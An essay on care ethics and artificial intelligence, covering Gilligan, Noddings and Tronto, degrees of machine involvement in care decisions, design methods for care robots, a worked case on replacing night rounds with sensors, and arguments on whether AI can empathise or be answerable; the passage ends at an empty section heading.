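# Care ethics and artificial intelligence: whether machines may take part in caregiving and in decisions about life and death

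## What care ethics says, and how a machine can take part in a decision

Care ethics is a moral theory that starts from relationships between people who depend on one another and focuses on how to respond well to a particular person's needs. It developed in the early 1980s, mainly in the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, as an alternative to theories based on universal duties or on adding up good and bad results. It has since spread into nursing, education, political theory and medical ethics. Some of its recent literature concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because hospitals, care homes and governments now use software and robots for tasks that people used to do for one another, such as watching a patient through the night, keeping a lonely resident company, and working out how much help a disabled person gets. Some of that software also affects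 whether a person lives or dies.

### Where the theory came from

Lawrence Kohlberg, Carol Gilligan's mentor at Harvard, devised a scale of moral development on which people progress towards universal principles, and girls scored lower on it than boys. According to Feminist Voices' *Carol Gilligan*, Kohlberg based his early theory only on studies of white male participants. Gilligan interviewed women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy, and argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that women reasoned in a style that Kohlberg's method did not detect.

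The usual illustration is Kohlberg's "Heinz dilemma," which asks whether a man should steal an overpriced drug to save his sick wife. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes two children's answers. Jake treats the question as a calculation in which life outweighs property, so he says Heinz should steal the drug. Amy says he shouldn't, because he might go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and she thinks the druggist would help if somebody explained the situation. Gilligan held that Amy's way of thinking was as mature as Jake's.

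The evidence for a difference between the sexes was always weak. Critics pointed to narrow samples, such as students at elite colleges, and wider samples produced more mixed results. Gilligan described the difference as one of theme rather than gender, and the philosophical claim does not depend on the psychological one. In Ethics of Care's interview *Carol Gilligan* (2011), she describes the ethic's logic as "inductive, contextual, psychological" and says its central idea is that everyone should have a voice and be listened to carefully.

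Noddings's *Caring* (1984) made the relation between a carer and a cared-for the theory's basic unit. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) describes what each of them contributes. The carer first attends to the other person to find out what he is going through. Her energy then turns towards his aims, which Noddings calls motivational displacement. Then she responds, and if she has to refuse what he wants, she does so in a way that keeps them talking. The cared-for shows that the care has reached him, perhaps with a nod or a further question, though he need not be grateful. Without that response there is no caring relation, however hard the carer tried.

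In 1984 Noddings stated this as a logical condition: W and X stand in a caring relation if and only if W cares for X and X recognises that W cares for X. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay came to hold much the same view. *Degrees of Care* (Bennett, 2023) objects that X's response can take so many forms that a carer could hardly tell which ones count, and that a yes-or-no test cuts short the more useful discussion of how good the care was. Bennett prefers to say that care comes in degrees. Noddings partly concedes this, writing that care which cannot get through to a paranoid person is "only partly actualized". Bennett's version seems easier to apply in medicine, since many patients are too ill to recognise anyone's care. But Noddings's condition prevents carers from being the only judges of their own care, which a looser condition might not.

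### Tronto's phases

The political theorist Joan Tronto, with Berenice Fisher, defined care more broadly than a relationship between two people. *Defining Care* (Tronto, 2008), which reprints pages from the 1993 book *Moral Boundaries*, gives their definition of care as everything people do to "maintain, continue, and repair" their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. That world includes bodies, selves and the environment. Critics complain that this covers nearly every human activity, but Tronto does set some limits. Play, making art, marketing a product and destroying things are generally not care. Armies mostly fall outside it too, because they protect citizens largely through destruction. Tronto distinguishes care, which starts from the other's needs, from protection, which presumes that the other means harm.

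Fisher and Tronto divide care into four phases. In *The Deeply Political Act of Caring*, Tronto (2016) links each phase to a moral quality that people acquire by practising it. Tronto later added a fifth phase, "caring with", which Ethics of Care's *Joan Tronto* links to solidarity and trust. The example in the last column expands one of Tronto's own.

| Phase | What happens | Moral quality | Example |
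|---|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness | A neighbour sees that a housebound woman cannot shop |
| Taking care of (later "caring for") | Someone accepts responsibility and plans a response | Responsibility | A charity raises money and finds volunteers |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence | A volunteer arrives with a hot meal |
| Care-receiving | The person responds, and the carers look again at the need | Responsiveness | The woman wants to feed herself, though the volunteer would be quicker |
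| Caring with | Citizens share out the work of care fairly | Solidarity and trust | The town settles who pays for the meals |

Tronto judges care by how well its phases fit together, and expects that they often won't. The volunteer has another client waiting, and the woman being helped is concerned about her dignity. A nurse may notice something that the physician in charge misses or thinks unimportant, but correcting the physician is often not part of the nurse's job. Tronto is also less strict than Noddings about who reports on the result. A baby or a patient in a coma can't say whether the care worked, so someone else has to check whether the need remains.

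Virginia Held treats care as both a practice (work that people do) and a value (a standard for judging whether they do it well). Held resists classing care as a virtue because that risks losing sight of the work. Kittay, in *Love's Labor* (1999), starts from people with serious disabilities and those who look after them. Kittay argues that theories of equality tacitly rely on somebody doing this work, so a just society owes support to the carers as well as to the people they look after.

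The same concern with dependence leads many care ethicists, Collins reports in *Care Ethics*, to hold a view called relational autonomy: people form and exercise their choices with the help, and under the pressure, of others. A frightened patient may work out what she wants only by talking it over with her daughter, but the daughter may also be the reason she says she does not want to be a burden. Collins notes that people can be too enmeshed in a relationship to judge its worth, so asking the patient is necessary but may not be enough.

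### One patient, four judges

Suppose an 81-year-old man with failing lungs says during the day that he wants the treatment, but pulls off his breathing mask every night. A nurse with eleven other patients has to decide at three in the morning whether to strap the mask back on.

A judge who reasons from duty asks what the man has agreed to and what any patient in his position may claim. If he understands what he is refusing, the nurse must respect his refusal, as she must anyone's. A judge who reasons from outcomes weighs the hours of low oxygen and the risk of death against the misery of the strap, and considers what twenty minutes of the nurse's time would do for the other eleven. A judge who reasons from virtue asks what a kind and sensible nurse would do, one with practical wisdom gained from years of nights like this.

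The care-based judge asks why the patient pulls off his mask. It may frighten him, or he may wake up confused and be unable to call out through it. The nurse sits down and asks him, tries another mask or stays until he sleeps, and comes back at four to see whether that worked. The judge also asks the hospital who left one nurse with twelve patients.

All four might approve of the same act, and a thoughtful Kantian would surely ask about the mask too. Some critics conclude that existing theories could absorb whatever care ethics adds, or that care ethics is just virtue ethics with care as one of the virtues. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, answers that the older theories evaluate acts, results or characters, and treat the relationship as derived from these. The contrast is sharpest with virtue ethics. Noddings describes teachers who work hard at what they assume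 their pupils need and tell them "Some day you'll thank me for this!" These teachers have a virtue, but no caring relation. In *Two Concepts of Caring* (1999), Noddings also gives moral credit to the recipient, even an infant who responds to its parent. So the virtue judge could reach a verdict by watching only the nurse, while the care judge must wait to see what happens to the man.

### The main objections

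Of the objections to care ethics, vagueness will trouble people with decisions to make first. A theory that distrusts general rules may have little to offer a nurse caught between two frightened patients. Collins concedes much of this. Sympathy can pull equally hard in two directions, and carers then need principles to decide whose interests come first. Principle should sometimes override sympathy, as when nurses divide their time or policymakers set priorities after a funding cut. Collins also proposes a principle that care ethicists could accept: if an important interest is going unfulfilled, and you can fulfil it without too much cost, you have a responsibility to do so. This gives the theory some content, but most of the difficulty in a crowded hospital lies in deciding what counts as "too much cost". A care ethicist who accepts principles for rationing has also accepted that carers cannot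 manage a waiting list by attending closely to one person.

The theory also seems to favour whoever is nearest. Noddings wrote in 1984 that we owe less to distant people when there is no hope of completing the care, and critics replied that this excuses well-off people from thinking about the world's poor. Noddings later accepted a stronger obligation to strangers, while still holding that nobody can care for everyone. Collins revises the theory more deeply, arguing that relationships matter because of what they do for the people in them. On this view, abusive relationships have no claim to protection, and we have reason to form new relationships, including ones with strangers through institutions. This version is quite different from the theory that began with Amy and the druggist, and a consequentialist could be fairly comfortable with it. It is still probably the version a public hospital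 needs, because a doctor who moved friends up the list would be corrupt, however warmly the doctor felt about them.

In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto (2010) calls this favouring of those close to us parochialism and counts it among care's two standing dangers. The other is paternalism, where carers assume that they know what the recipient needs better than the recipient does. Noddings guards against this by distinguishing expressed needs from assumed ones and by amending the golden rule: do to others, as nearly as possible, what they would want done to them. Collins adds that good intentions make an act caring, but its moral value also depends on whether it actually serves important interests, including the person's independence. Tronto's seven warning signs of bad institutional care include forms of paternalism, such as treating needs as already known and shutting recipients out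 of judgements because they lack expertise.

These replies work well for someone who can speak up and persist, but less well for someone who can't. Collins says only that the interests that matter will "in many cases" be those the recipient endorses, which doesn't cover a patient who is silent.

The remaining objection is about the carers. Several critics around 1990 called the theory a slave morality, Nietzsche's term for a code in which oppressed people make virtues out of their own subservience. Women do most of the work of care, often to their economic loss, and in the United States the worst-paid care workers are mostly women of colour. Praising their devotion may help to keep them in this position. Tronto responds by making the division of labour part of the theory. She uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the position of people who can ignore hardships they do not face,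 such as an employer who pays the maid the going rate and never wonders who is minding the maid's children. Kittay's demand for public support of carers also addresses the objection. Gilligan adds that care is a "feminine" ethic only within a patriarchal society, and that in a democracy it is a human one.

That seems a fair answer to the charge that care ethicists glorify self-sacrifice, though acknowledging the burden does not reduce it. The burden also gives care ethicists a reason to want machines. If the work is heavy, badly paid and understaffed, a device that lifts a patient or fills in the notes might free a person to sit down and ask about the mask. Kimani reports that health systems are turning to AI under these pressures, as chronic illness increases and staff shortages persist, and that they have so far used it mostly for administrative or assistive tasks.

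### Four degrees of machine involvement

"Letting a machine decide" can mean several quite different arrangements. They differ in how far the machine's output settles what happens to the person.

1. **It informs.** A bedside monitor shows that a patient's oxygen is falling, and the nurse works out what to do.
2. **It recommends.** A program reads a chest scan and proposes a treatment, and nothing follows until a doctor orders it.
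3. **It decides subject to override.** A scoring tool assigns an older woman a level of home care, which stands unless an assessor replaces it.
4. **It decides without override.** An implanted defibrillator detects a lethal heart rhythm and delivers a shock before anyone could step in.

An override is the power of a human assessor or clinician to replace the machine's result with their own. The quickest way to tell whether a system recommends or decides is to ask what happens if the humans do nothing. If a program only recommends a treatment, the patient does not receive it until someone acts, whereas a decision subject to override takes effect unless someone who disagrees makes the effort to change it. If nobody has the authority, time and information to use the override, the system decides without override, even if its manual provides for one.

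The degree belongs to a decision, not to a device. One hospital system may inform the choice of drug and decide the order of the waiting list. It can also drift. A doctor with four minutes per patient may accept every recommendation, and then the program is deciding in all but name. Even a machine that only informs has some influence over the result, because, as Kimani points out, prompts can shift what clinicians think important. (Which of Tronto's phases a device touches is a separate matter, and designers have methods for working that out.)

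A higher degree is not automatically worse. Few people object to the defibrillator, although it acts alone and a life depends on it. There is only one thing for it to do, delay would kill the patient, the patient agreed to it beforehand, and the cardiologist who chose the settings can explain them to the patient afterwards. This last feature is answerability, which means that someone can be asked to justify a decision to the person it affects and can be held to account for it. A recommendation to withdraw treatment from an unconscious patient is two degrees lower but deserves much more worry.

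All of this applies even to a simple machine. A form might give two points for needing help with washing, two for a fall in the past year and one for living alone. Anyone who scores five points is offered a place in assisted living, and anyone who scores lower gets a weekly visit. A committee chose those weights. A learned model would take its weights from thousands of past cases, and might combine the answers in ways that are hard to follow. But both compute a result *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) from the answers on the form. Two people with the same answers get the same result, and a fact that has no place on the form cannot change it.

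Tronto describes a frail woman with osteoporosis who refuses to move into assisted living because the places near her do not take pets, and her life would be much poorer without her dog. She may well score five on the imaginary form, which would get her the offer she has already refused. A learned model with the same inputs would also have no information about the dog. Whether a committee or a computer set the weights, she needs a person who can find out about the dog and is allowed to act on that knowledge.

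The two kinds of tool do differ in that anyone can read a points table and dispute a line of it, while a learned model is harder to challenge. A learned model can also perpetuate old injustices. Kimani cites studies in which clinical risk scores disadvantaged marginalised groups because past disparities were built into them. A committee that writes a points table can have the same blind spots, but they are visible in the table. Rules of either kind also reduce the influence of an assessor's tiredness or favouritism, which may help a woman whose assessor dislikes her.

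A clerk with a pencil who must apply a points table exactly has no more say over the outcome than a computer would. The decision is automated in the sense that matters here, because a rule fixes the outcome and the person only enters the data. A scoring tool, such as the one Australia uses to assess older people for home care, therefore raises the same question as a model with millions of learned weights.

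## Working out which parts of care a machine would take over

People who propose a machine for a hospital or care home usually name one task for it, such as lifting residents or watching them at night. The carer who does that task now often does other work at the same time that nobody has written down. Care ethicists and nurses have developed methods for identifying this unrecorded work before anyone buys the machine. Most of these writers discuss lifting a patient out of bed, which makes their methods easy to compare.

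### Describing the work before the machine arrives

Value-sensitive design is an approach to building computer systems in which designers consider moral and social values throughout the process. Critics complained that it gave designers no grounds for choosing one set of values over another. In *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe (2016) answers them with care-centred value-sensitive design. It takes its values from Tronto's four moral qualities, though van Wynsberghe calls responsiveness "reciprocity".

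An evaluator looks at five components: the context (a ward, a nursing home, a private house), the practice (lifting, bathing, feeding), the actors, the type of robot (whether it assists, enables or replaces the carer), and how the four qualities appear in the work. The evaluation then has six steps.

1. Visit the place and record how people do the work now.
2. Write down who has which role and where each of the four qualities appears.
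3. List what the robot can do, what it looks like and how much human input it needs.
4. Describe the same work with the robot in it, from observation if possible and otherwise from its intended use.
5. Compare the two descriptions. Look at who has gained or lost a responsibility, what has happened to contact between people, and which qualities have become stronger or weaker.
6. Recommend changes to the design, to the way staff use the robot, or to policy.

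Van Wynsberghe insists that step 2 describe the work as it actually happens, including its faults. This matters because almost any robot would compare poorly with an idealized nurse.

The slides *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, also by van Wynsberghe, apply the method to lifting patients in a nursing home. The practice there already falls well short of the ideal. A nurse operates a mechanical lift while watching its remote control, and the patient hangs too high for eye contact. Nobody touches the patient during the lift.

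Van Wynsberghe then compares two machines for lifting patients. RI-MAN, a Japanese robot, does the lifting by itself, so all four qualities pass to it. The patient learns to trust the machine and may not trust the human carer later. HAL is a powered exoskeleton worn by the nurse that takes some of the weight. The nurse and patient can still attend and respond to each other, while the nurse shares competence and responsibility with the device. Van Wynsberghe judges HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes because carers there depend on trust. A patient who trusts the nurse is more likely to be honest about symptoms and take medication.

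RI-MAN might still suit a private home. In the University of Twente's *Designing robots with care*, van Wynsberghe says nobody can simply declare one robot suitable for care and another unsuitable: "You need to reassess each case individually."

The verdict on HAL rests on a plausible account of trust, but the slides offer no measurements of trust. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) reports finding no empirical study that had followed the method, although many researchers cite it. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a mechanical engineering thesis at Delft, tries to make the method usable by roboticists. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) extends it to the emotional work that carers do and the risk that employers exploit them.

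### What each phase tends to turn into

An evaluator at step 5 has to know what kinds of change to look for. Kimani suggests one kind for each of Tronto's first four phases.

When a machine takes over attentiveness, it relies on sensors that respond to signals somebody chose in advance. The evaluator should find out who chose them and which needs would produce no signal. Kimani cites pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Researchers validated these devices mainly on lighter skin, and the devices overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, so staff can miss a dangerous decline. Kimani also expects nurses who watch patients remotely to get worse at spotting needs that the system does not measure, much as doctors who rely only on tests stop learning what tests miss.

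Responsibility becomes oversight when the carer supervises a system, and designers, managers and regulators each hold some of the responsibility that the carer used to have for a person. A resident's distress can go unanswered even though the system works exactly as its makers intended and no one in particular has failed. A practical test is whether anyone can name the person who would have to explain this to the resident's family.

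When a machine takes over a care task, competence comes to mean optimisation, which managers can measure by speed and accuracy. A dispensing machine can deliver the right drug in the right dose, but a nurse holding the same pills may see that the patient is more confused than yesterday and decide to wait. The evaluator should ask which such judgements the carer makes during the task, and whether anyone will still be able to make them.

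When a machine takes over responsiveness, that part of care becomes adaptive feedback. A robot can adjust its sounds until an agitated resident calms down, whereas a carer might be troubled by the agitation and wonder what is causing it. Because the robot's designers set out to produce calm, the care home may record a success without anyone learning what was wrong.

Kimani's argument is conceptual, and the claim that carers will lose the ability to notice unmeasured needs is a prediction. Kimani also grants that sensors can pick up patterns no human would perceive. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026) likewise concludes that robots cannot care in the full sense, but adds that they may be well suited to monitoring and routine tasks. It says the time they save could go to human company. Whether the time is used that way depends on the employer, so the four changes are more useful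 as things to check for than as a forecast.

### Separating the errand from the visit

In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) begin by distinguishing activities by their point. People do a goal-directed activity mainly for a result outside the activity itself, as when they drive to get somewhere or a surgeon operates to restore a patient's health. The point of a practice-oriented activity, such as reading a novel or having a drink with friends, lies largely in doing it. Most activities have both kinds of point, and the same action can be truly described in several ways. For example, a man who moves a handle up and down is also pumping water, contracting his muscles and doing his job.

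To use this method, someone describes the care activity in detail, sorts its aims into those inside the activity and those outside it, and checks whether the goal-directed part can be physically separated from the rest. If it can, a machine may take over that part, provided the carer stays connected to the patient and accountable for the result.

Urine collection on a children's cancer ward can be divided between a nurse and a robot. The laboratory needs samples to test for chemotherapy toxins, which can pass through a nurse's skin, and nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing. The collection may also embarrass the child. An imagined robot, the "wee-bot", would travel to the room and wait for a nurse to confirm that she is there. It would take the sample from the toilet or waste bin, without touching the child, and bring it out to the nurse. She would then either send the robot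 to the laboratory or have it do the test itself. She would not handle the urine, but she would know that the collection had happened and would remain responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

Lifting is harder to divide into separate tasks. While moving a patient from bed to wheelchair, a carer makes eye contact, checks the patient's physical and neurological state, and shows that she can be trusted to hold a frightened person. Some patients value all this, while others just want to get to the wheelchair and would rather do it without company. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate, so they would largely leave the choice to the patient, within the limits of a nursing home's shared routines. They also warn that once institutions have bought the machines, economic pressure may remove the human option. Residents can choose a human carer only if the home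 keeps enough staff.

### A default rule for nurses

Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) proposed, roughly, that AI and humans work as partners, with each task going to whichever does it better. In *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, Stokes and Palmer (2020) accept the partnership but reject this way of dividing the work. They note that software can already beat people at reading fleeting facial expressions, and they see no reason to expect humans to keep an advantage at any particular task. If nursing is only a list of tasks, dividing it this way will eventually leave nurses with no work.

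Stokes and Palmer ask the reader to imagine a hospital where machines have taken over care. Robots diagnose perfectly, meals arrive before the patient asks for them, nobody makes a mistake from tiredness, and treatment costs less. Stokes and Palmer expect most people to feel that something is missing. They may be right, but a patient who has just spent a night on a trolley in a corridor might feel this less strongly, and the intuition has to be weighed against a better safety record.

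Their rule combines two distinctions that nurses already use. The first is between direct care, given with the patient, and indirect care, done elsewhere on the patient's behalf. The second is between fundamental care, which meets basic physical and psychosocial needs such as food, washing, sleep, comfort and dignity, and the other tasks that support it.

| | Fundamental care | Non-fundamental care |
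|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | A human is present by default, though a robot may do the mechanical part, such as moving the spoon | Strong reasons remain for involving a human |
| **Indirect** | Human oversight may be enough | A machine may do the whole job, such as fetching supplies |

Outside the top left box, a machine must not violate the core values of nursing or take over the parts of caring that only people can do, and it must support or expand nurses' opportunities to do those parts. The default has exceptions. A patient may prefer a robot without human company, and a short-staffed hospital or an emergency may sometimes require one.

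### Where the methods disagree

If RI-MAN lifts a nursing-home resident while a nurse stands in the room, this could satisfy Stokes and Palmer's default. It looks much worse by van Wynsberghe's comparison, since the robot does everything that used to build trust. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would ask what the resident prefers. Kimani's analysis doesn't settle the case, but an evaluator using it would ask who is responsible for the resident if she is frightened and the robot does not detect it.

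The old mechanical lift is a hard case for the default rule because the nurse is in the room but is looking at the remote control. Stokes and Palmer do specify that the presence must be caring, but a manager cannot schedule that. Van Wynsberghe's method handles this case better because the evaluator records what the nurse is attending to.

Stokes and Palmer treat a staff shortage as a reason to let a machine take over now and then. Kimani sees shortages as part of what needs explaining, since years of undervaluing care work have made robots seem necessary. A home that is short of staff every night could use this exception permanently, so anyone adopting their rule should limit how often the exception applies and record each use.

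### Whether care can be split at all

All four methods divide care into parts, and some people think the division itself is a mistake. Van Wynsberghe's account of bathing shows why. The carer draws the curtain, chats, tests the water and washes the patient, and the trust this builds helps later when the patient has to take a pill. A list with "bathing" and "medication" on separate lines would miss the connection.

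Vallès-Peris and Domènech (2021), in *Caring in the in-between*, take the objection further. They worked with a children's hospital in Barcelona that was introducing robots, including robotic pets to reduce anxiety before operations. Their research included design sessions with 60 six-year-olds and focus groups with nurses, volunteers and relatives. They argue that studying only the child and the robot leaves out too much, because the child's well-being depends on how the robot fits into the whole network of care around the child. *Living with a robot at home* (2026) similarly reports that what robots could do for older adults depended on users, caregivers, infrastructure and organisational conditions.

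This is good evidence against judging a machine by its task alone, but it does not show that care cannot be divided. Hospitals already split one patient's care among nurses, porters, physiotherapists and cleaners, and Tronto's account allows different people to carry out different phases of care. Dividing care causes problems when nobody coordinates the parts, which is why the wee-bot's designers would make it report to a nurse. The objection seems weak for urine collection but strong for lifting, because the few minutes spent lifting a patient serve several purposes at once.

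It has more force when machines take over several tasks. One robot brings the towels, another brings the pills and a sensor takes the pulse. Each may pass every test above, and a resident could still go most of a day without company. An evaluator who considers one machine at a time could easily miss this. A home can guard against it by measuring how much human contact each resident gets in a day, before and after it buys each machine.

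### What caregivers think

People who work in care also distinguish between tasks. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 298 people with professional experience or affiliation in healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. The respondents watched videos of robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs and assist with walking, rated each one on seven-point scales, and could add comments.

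Respondents liked all four robots, giving them average overall ratings from 5.5 to 6.6. On the ethical scale, robots for walking and delivery scored higher than robots for monitoring and for helping patients into bed, but the largest of these gaps was about a third of a point. Respondents in Mexico and Chile were generally more positive than those in the United States but less likely to expect to use the robots. The authors suggest cost and unequal access as a possible reason.

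The comments are more informative than the scores. Respondents often thought that using robots to monitor patients would erode clinical skills, and one worried that trainees would become "lazier" if schools stopped teaching them to take vital signs. Others described taking vital signs as a chance for contact and emotional support, and wanted a human to oversee the machine. Care ethicists who stress human touch should take seriously that many respondents thought help from a machine could protect a patient's dignity during a transfer, since being moved by another person can feel exposing.

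Caregivers share Kimani's worry about lost skill, but that does not show that the loss occurs. Londoño and colleagues recruited respondents online, had them judge videos without using the robots, and did not survey patients.

### A worked case: replacing the night round

An imaginary home for 24 people with dementia has two carers on duty from ten at night until six in the morning. Every two hours, starting at ten, they look into each room, which takes three minutes per resident. The four rounds use 288 minutes of staff time. The manager proposes to replace the rounds with bed and door sensors, which send an alert when a resident moves restlessly or has been out of bed for five minutes.

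Once the rounds stop, a resident who triggers no alert gets no visit unless a carer makes a point of going in. The system therefore determines by default who gets a visit, even if the supplier says that the sensors only inform the carers.

Van Wynsberghe's method starts with an account of what the rounds do well and badly. A good carer smells a wet sheet, pulls up a blanket and sees that someone hasn't touched her water. She knows that the retired baker gets up at four because he did so for forty years, and that he'd like some tea. But the rounds also wake light sleepers, and a tired carer may only glance through the door. A resident who falls just after the two o'clock check could lie on the floor until the next one at four. The sensors would improve on this considerably.

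Van Wynsberghe requires both people in a care practice to take part with intention. This complicates the method because a sleeping resident, like an infant or someone in a coma, can't be a reciprocal partner at that moment. Van Wynsberghe says such people still deserve care. For a night round it makes more sense to follow Tronto and let somebody else check whether the need remains.

Under Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe's approach, checking whether someone has fallen is a goal-directed part of the round that sensors can take over. Going into the room is part of comforting a frightened resident. Residents who can express a view should have a say, and the home needs enough staff to keep visiting anyone who refuses a sensor.

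The result of applying Stokes and Palmer's rule depends on whether the manager classifies the work before or after buying the sensors. Looking after a resident's sleep and comfort at the bedside is both direct and fundamental, so a human should be there. Watching for alerts at a desk is indirect, so oversight may be enough. The manager should classify the work as it was before the purchase, because buying the sensors would otherwise lower the standard used to judge that purchase.

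The table applies Kimani's analysis to the proposal and adds Tronto's fifth phase.

| Phase | Kept | Moved to someone else | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | Detection of falls and wandering, sooner than before | The supplier and manager choose which signals count | The wet sheet, and the resident who lies still in pain or fear |
| Taking responsibility | The carers on duty answer alerts | The manager answers for ending the rounds, and a technician for faulty sensors | The carers' routine duty to look in on everyone |
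| Doing the work | Skilled help once a carer arrives | The alert settings determine whom the carers visit | The blanket and the water, and practice at reading residents at night |
| Seeing the response | Carers see how residents respond after an alert | Day staff must ask the others how they slept | The night-time reactions of residents who trigger no alert |
| Caring with | The home still owes everyone a safe night | The owner decides what to do with the saved hours | The say of families and carers, if the owner decides alone |

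How the owner uses the saved hours may matter more than the sensors. Two carers have 960 minutes between them each night, and the rounds leave 672 for everything else. Suppose sensors replace the rounds and produce 20 alerts a night, each taking six minutes, for a total of 120 minutes. If both carers stay, they have 840 minutes for helping residents to the toilet and sitting with those who can't sleep. If the owner cuts one post, the remaining carer has 360. Keeping both carers could meet Stokes and Palmer's demand that a machine expand the opportunities for human care, but cutting a post fails it, even though the equipment is the same.

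On these assumptions the home has good reason to add sensors but little reason to abolish the rounds straight away. Vallès-Peris and Domènech recommend introducing technology in progressive, reversible steps. The home could run both systems for a month while the carers record every need they find that the sensors missed. If they find almost none, the manager can drop some of the rounds, starting with those for residents whom the visits wake. If they keep finding wet beds and frightened people, the rounds should stay. The owner shouldn't cut the second post during the trial, since restarting a round is much easier than replacing a carer who has left.

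## Deciding whether a machine can care

Nobody thinks a bed sensor cares about the resident it monitors. It is harder to be sure about a chatbot that asks her how she slept, records her worries about her son and answers gently at four in the morning. A care home might fairly count these conversations as part of her care if the chatbot can care about her. If it can't, the conversations may still do her good, but the home owes her care beyond them.

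### Weizenbaum and the people who confided in ELIZA

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning people's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum was shocked that people wanted to talk to the program in private and that therapists suggested automating therapy, according to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*.

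Weizenbaum responded with a book in 1976. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises the book as separating deciding, which is computation and can therefore be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement.

1. Some tasks require a person to choose, not just to compute an answer.
2. Choosing well takes judgement, which draws on compassion and wisdom as well as calculation.
3. Computers will always lack compassion and wisdom.
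4. So people should not give these tasks to computers, however capable the computers become.

The University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn’t do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as Weizenbaum's examples of work that should not be left to computers. He was especially worried about large programs whose particular outputs nobody could explain.

Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reports that Weizenbaum was willing to consider a computer with some sense of itself "a kind of animal". He still held that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans". But he wrote, in a passage quoted in Goodreads' *Computer Power and Human Reason Quotes*, that his judgements had no moral force except on himself. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who were not alarmed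 could use the book to sharpen their moral criteria.

ELIZA shows that people can feel heard by a program that has almost no information about what they mean, so feeling heard is poor evidence that anyone has listened. The claim that computers will *always* lack compassion needs more support than ELIZA provides.

### Empathy and vulnerability

Later writers have tried to identify what the machine lacks. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) concludes that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". It starts from what empathy does for patients. Patients often hint at their emotions and wait to see whether the doctor notices before saying more. They are more likely to follow treatment if they trust the doctor, and they trust a doctor who seems genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who sense empathy when they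 hear their diagnosis cope better afterwards.

1. These benefits depend on the patient's sense that someone is following her feelings as they change and is worried about her.
2. Following her feelings in this way takes attention guided by one's own emotions and by a wish to help.
3. An AI system can classify emotions and infer needs, but it has no emotions or wish to help.
4. So an AI system cannot empathise with her.

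Montemayor and colleagues deny that this argument is about consciousness. They say a person who empathises needs no special inner sensation, because her attention is on the patient. In their view, a machine lacks the motive to care, and they expect that even a conscious machine made of silicon would lack it.

That protects the argument from some future advances in engineering, but it creates a difficulty, because if the benefits come from the patient's feeling that someone is with her, a program that produced this feeling might also produce the benefits. Montemayor and colleagues reply that the program would help only by accident, since it isn't trying to help. "Accident" seems the wrong word, because a smoke alarm isn't trying to help either, and it doesn't go off in a fire by accident.

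*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* questions the definition of empathy. In health care, empathy usually means understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI can plausibly do. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, adds that simulated empathy could improve people's welfare and would avoid some of the biases in human empathy.

The "immoral" half of the argument is stronger. Montemayor and colleagues accept that an AI program might work as a smart journal that gives people feedback on their emotions. They object to calling this empathy, because health systems under financial pressure could use the word to justify paying for fewer hours of human attention. Patients might then expect less human attention.

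A different argument starts from mortality. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) puts it very briefly.

1. Only a being that can die can care.
2. An AI system cannot die.
3. So an AI system cannot care.

A carer who has been frightened herself may well recognise fear in a patient sooner. But a nurse who became immortal could still worry about her patients, so mortality doesn't seem necessary for caring.

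Santa Clara University's *do you think you understand ai consciousness* quotes the 2026 papal encyclical as stating that AI systems have no experiences or bodies and feel neither joy nor pain. Critics object that the encyclical ignores the arguments that AI models may be conscious or become so. A hospital that has to decide this year whether to use a chatbot can't wait for philosophers to settle whether AI is conscious.

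### Someone who answers for the care

The argument from answerability avoids that problem. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) defines clinical care as responding to needs in context as they arise, attending to the patient as a particular person, and being answerable for how one interprets and meets those needs.

1. Caring for a patient includes being answerable to her.
2. To be answerable, one must be able to justify what one did, respond to criticism and take the blame if it was wrong.
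3. AI systems that deal with patients, as companies now build and deploy them, cannot fill this role.
4. So they cannot replace a caregiver, though they may assist one.

Wagner describes a patient who gets automated messages after leaving hospital. The system asks about pain and fever, then reassures her or tells her to seek help. It may catch warning signs, but if no professional is following the exchange, nobody can notice what she leaves out or answer for a mistaken reassurance.

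Wagner objects mainly to AI-substitutive care, where a system replaces some of this contact. Wagner thinks AI-assisted care, where clinicians use a system but remain answerable, can be defensible. AI-mediated care lies between the two, with the system structuring or filtering what passes between clinician and patient. For example, a triage chatbot may send the doctor a summary and an urgency category. A hurried doctor may then confirm the summary instead of asking for the patient's own account.

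The requirement that a carer be answerable is too strict as a theory of caring in general. A five-year-old who brings her feverish mother a glass of water cares about her, though nobody holds the child answerable. The requirement is much more convincing as an account of what a hospital owes its patients. An administrator can also find out who is answerable for a chatbot's reassurance, while nobody can find out whether the chatbot is conscious.

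### Comfort that depends on a mistake

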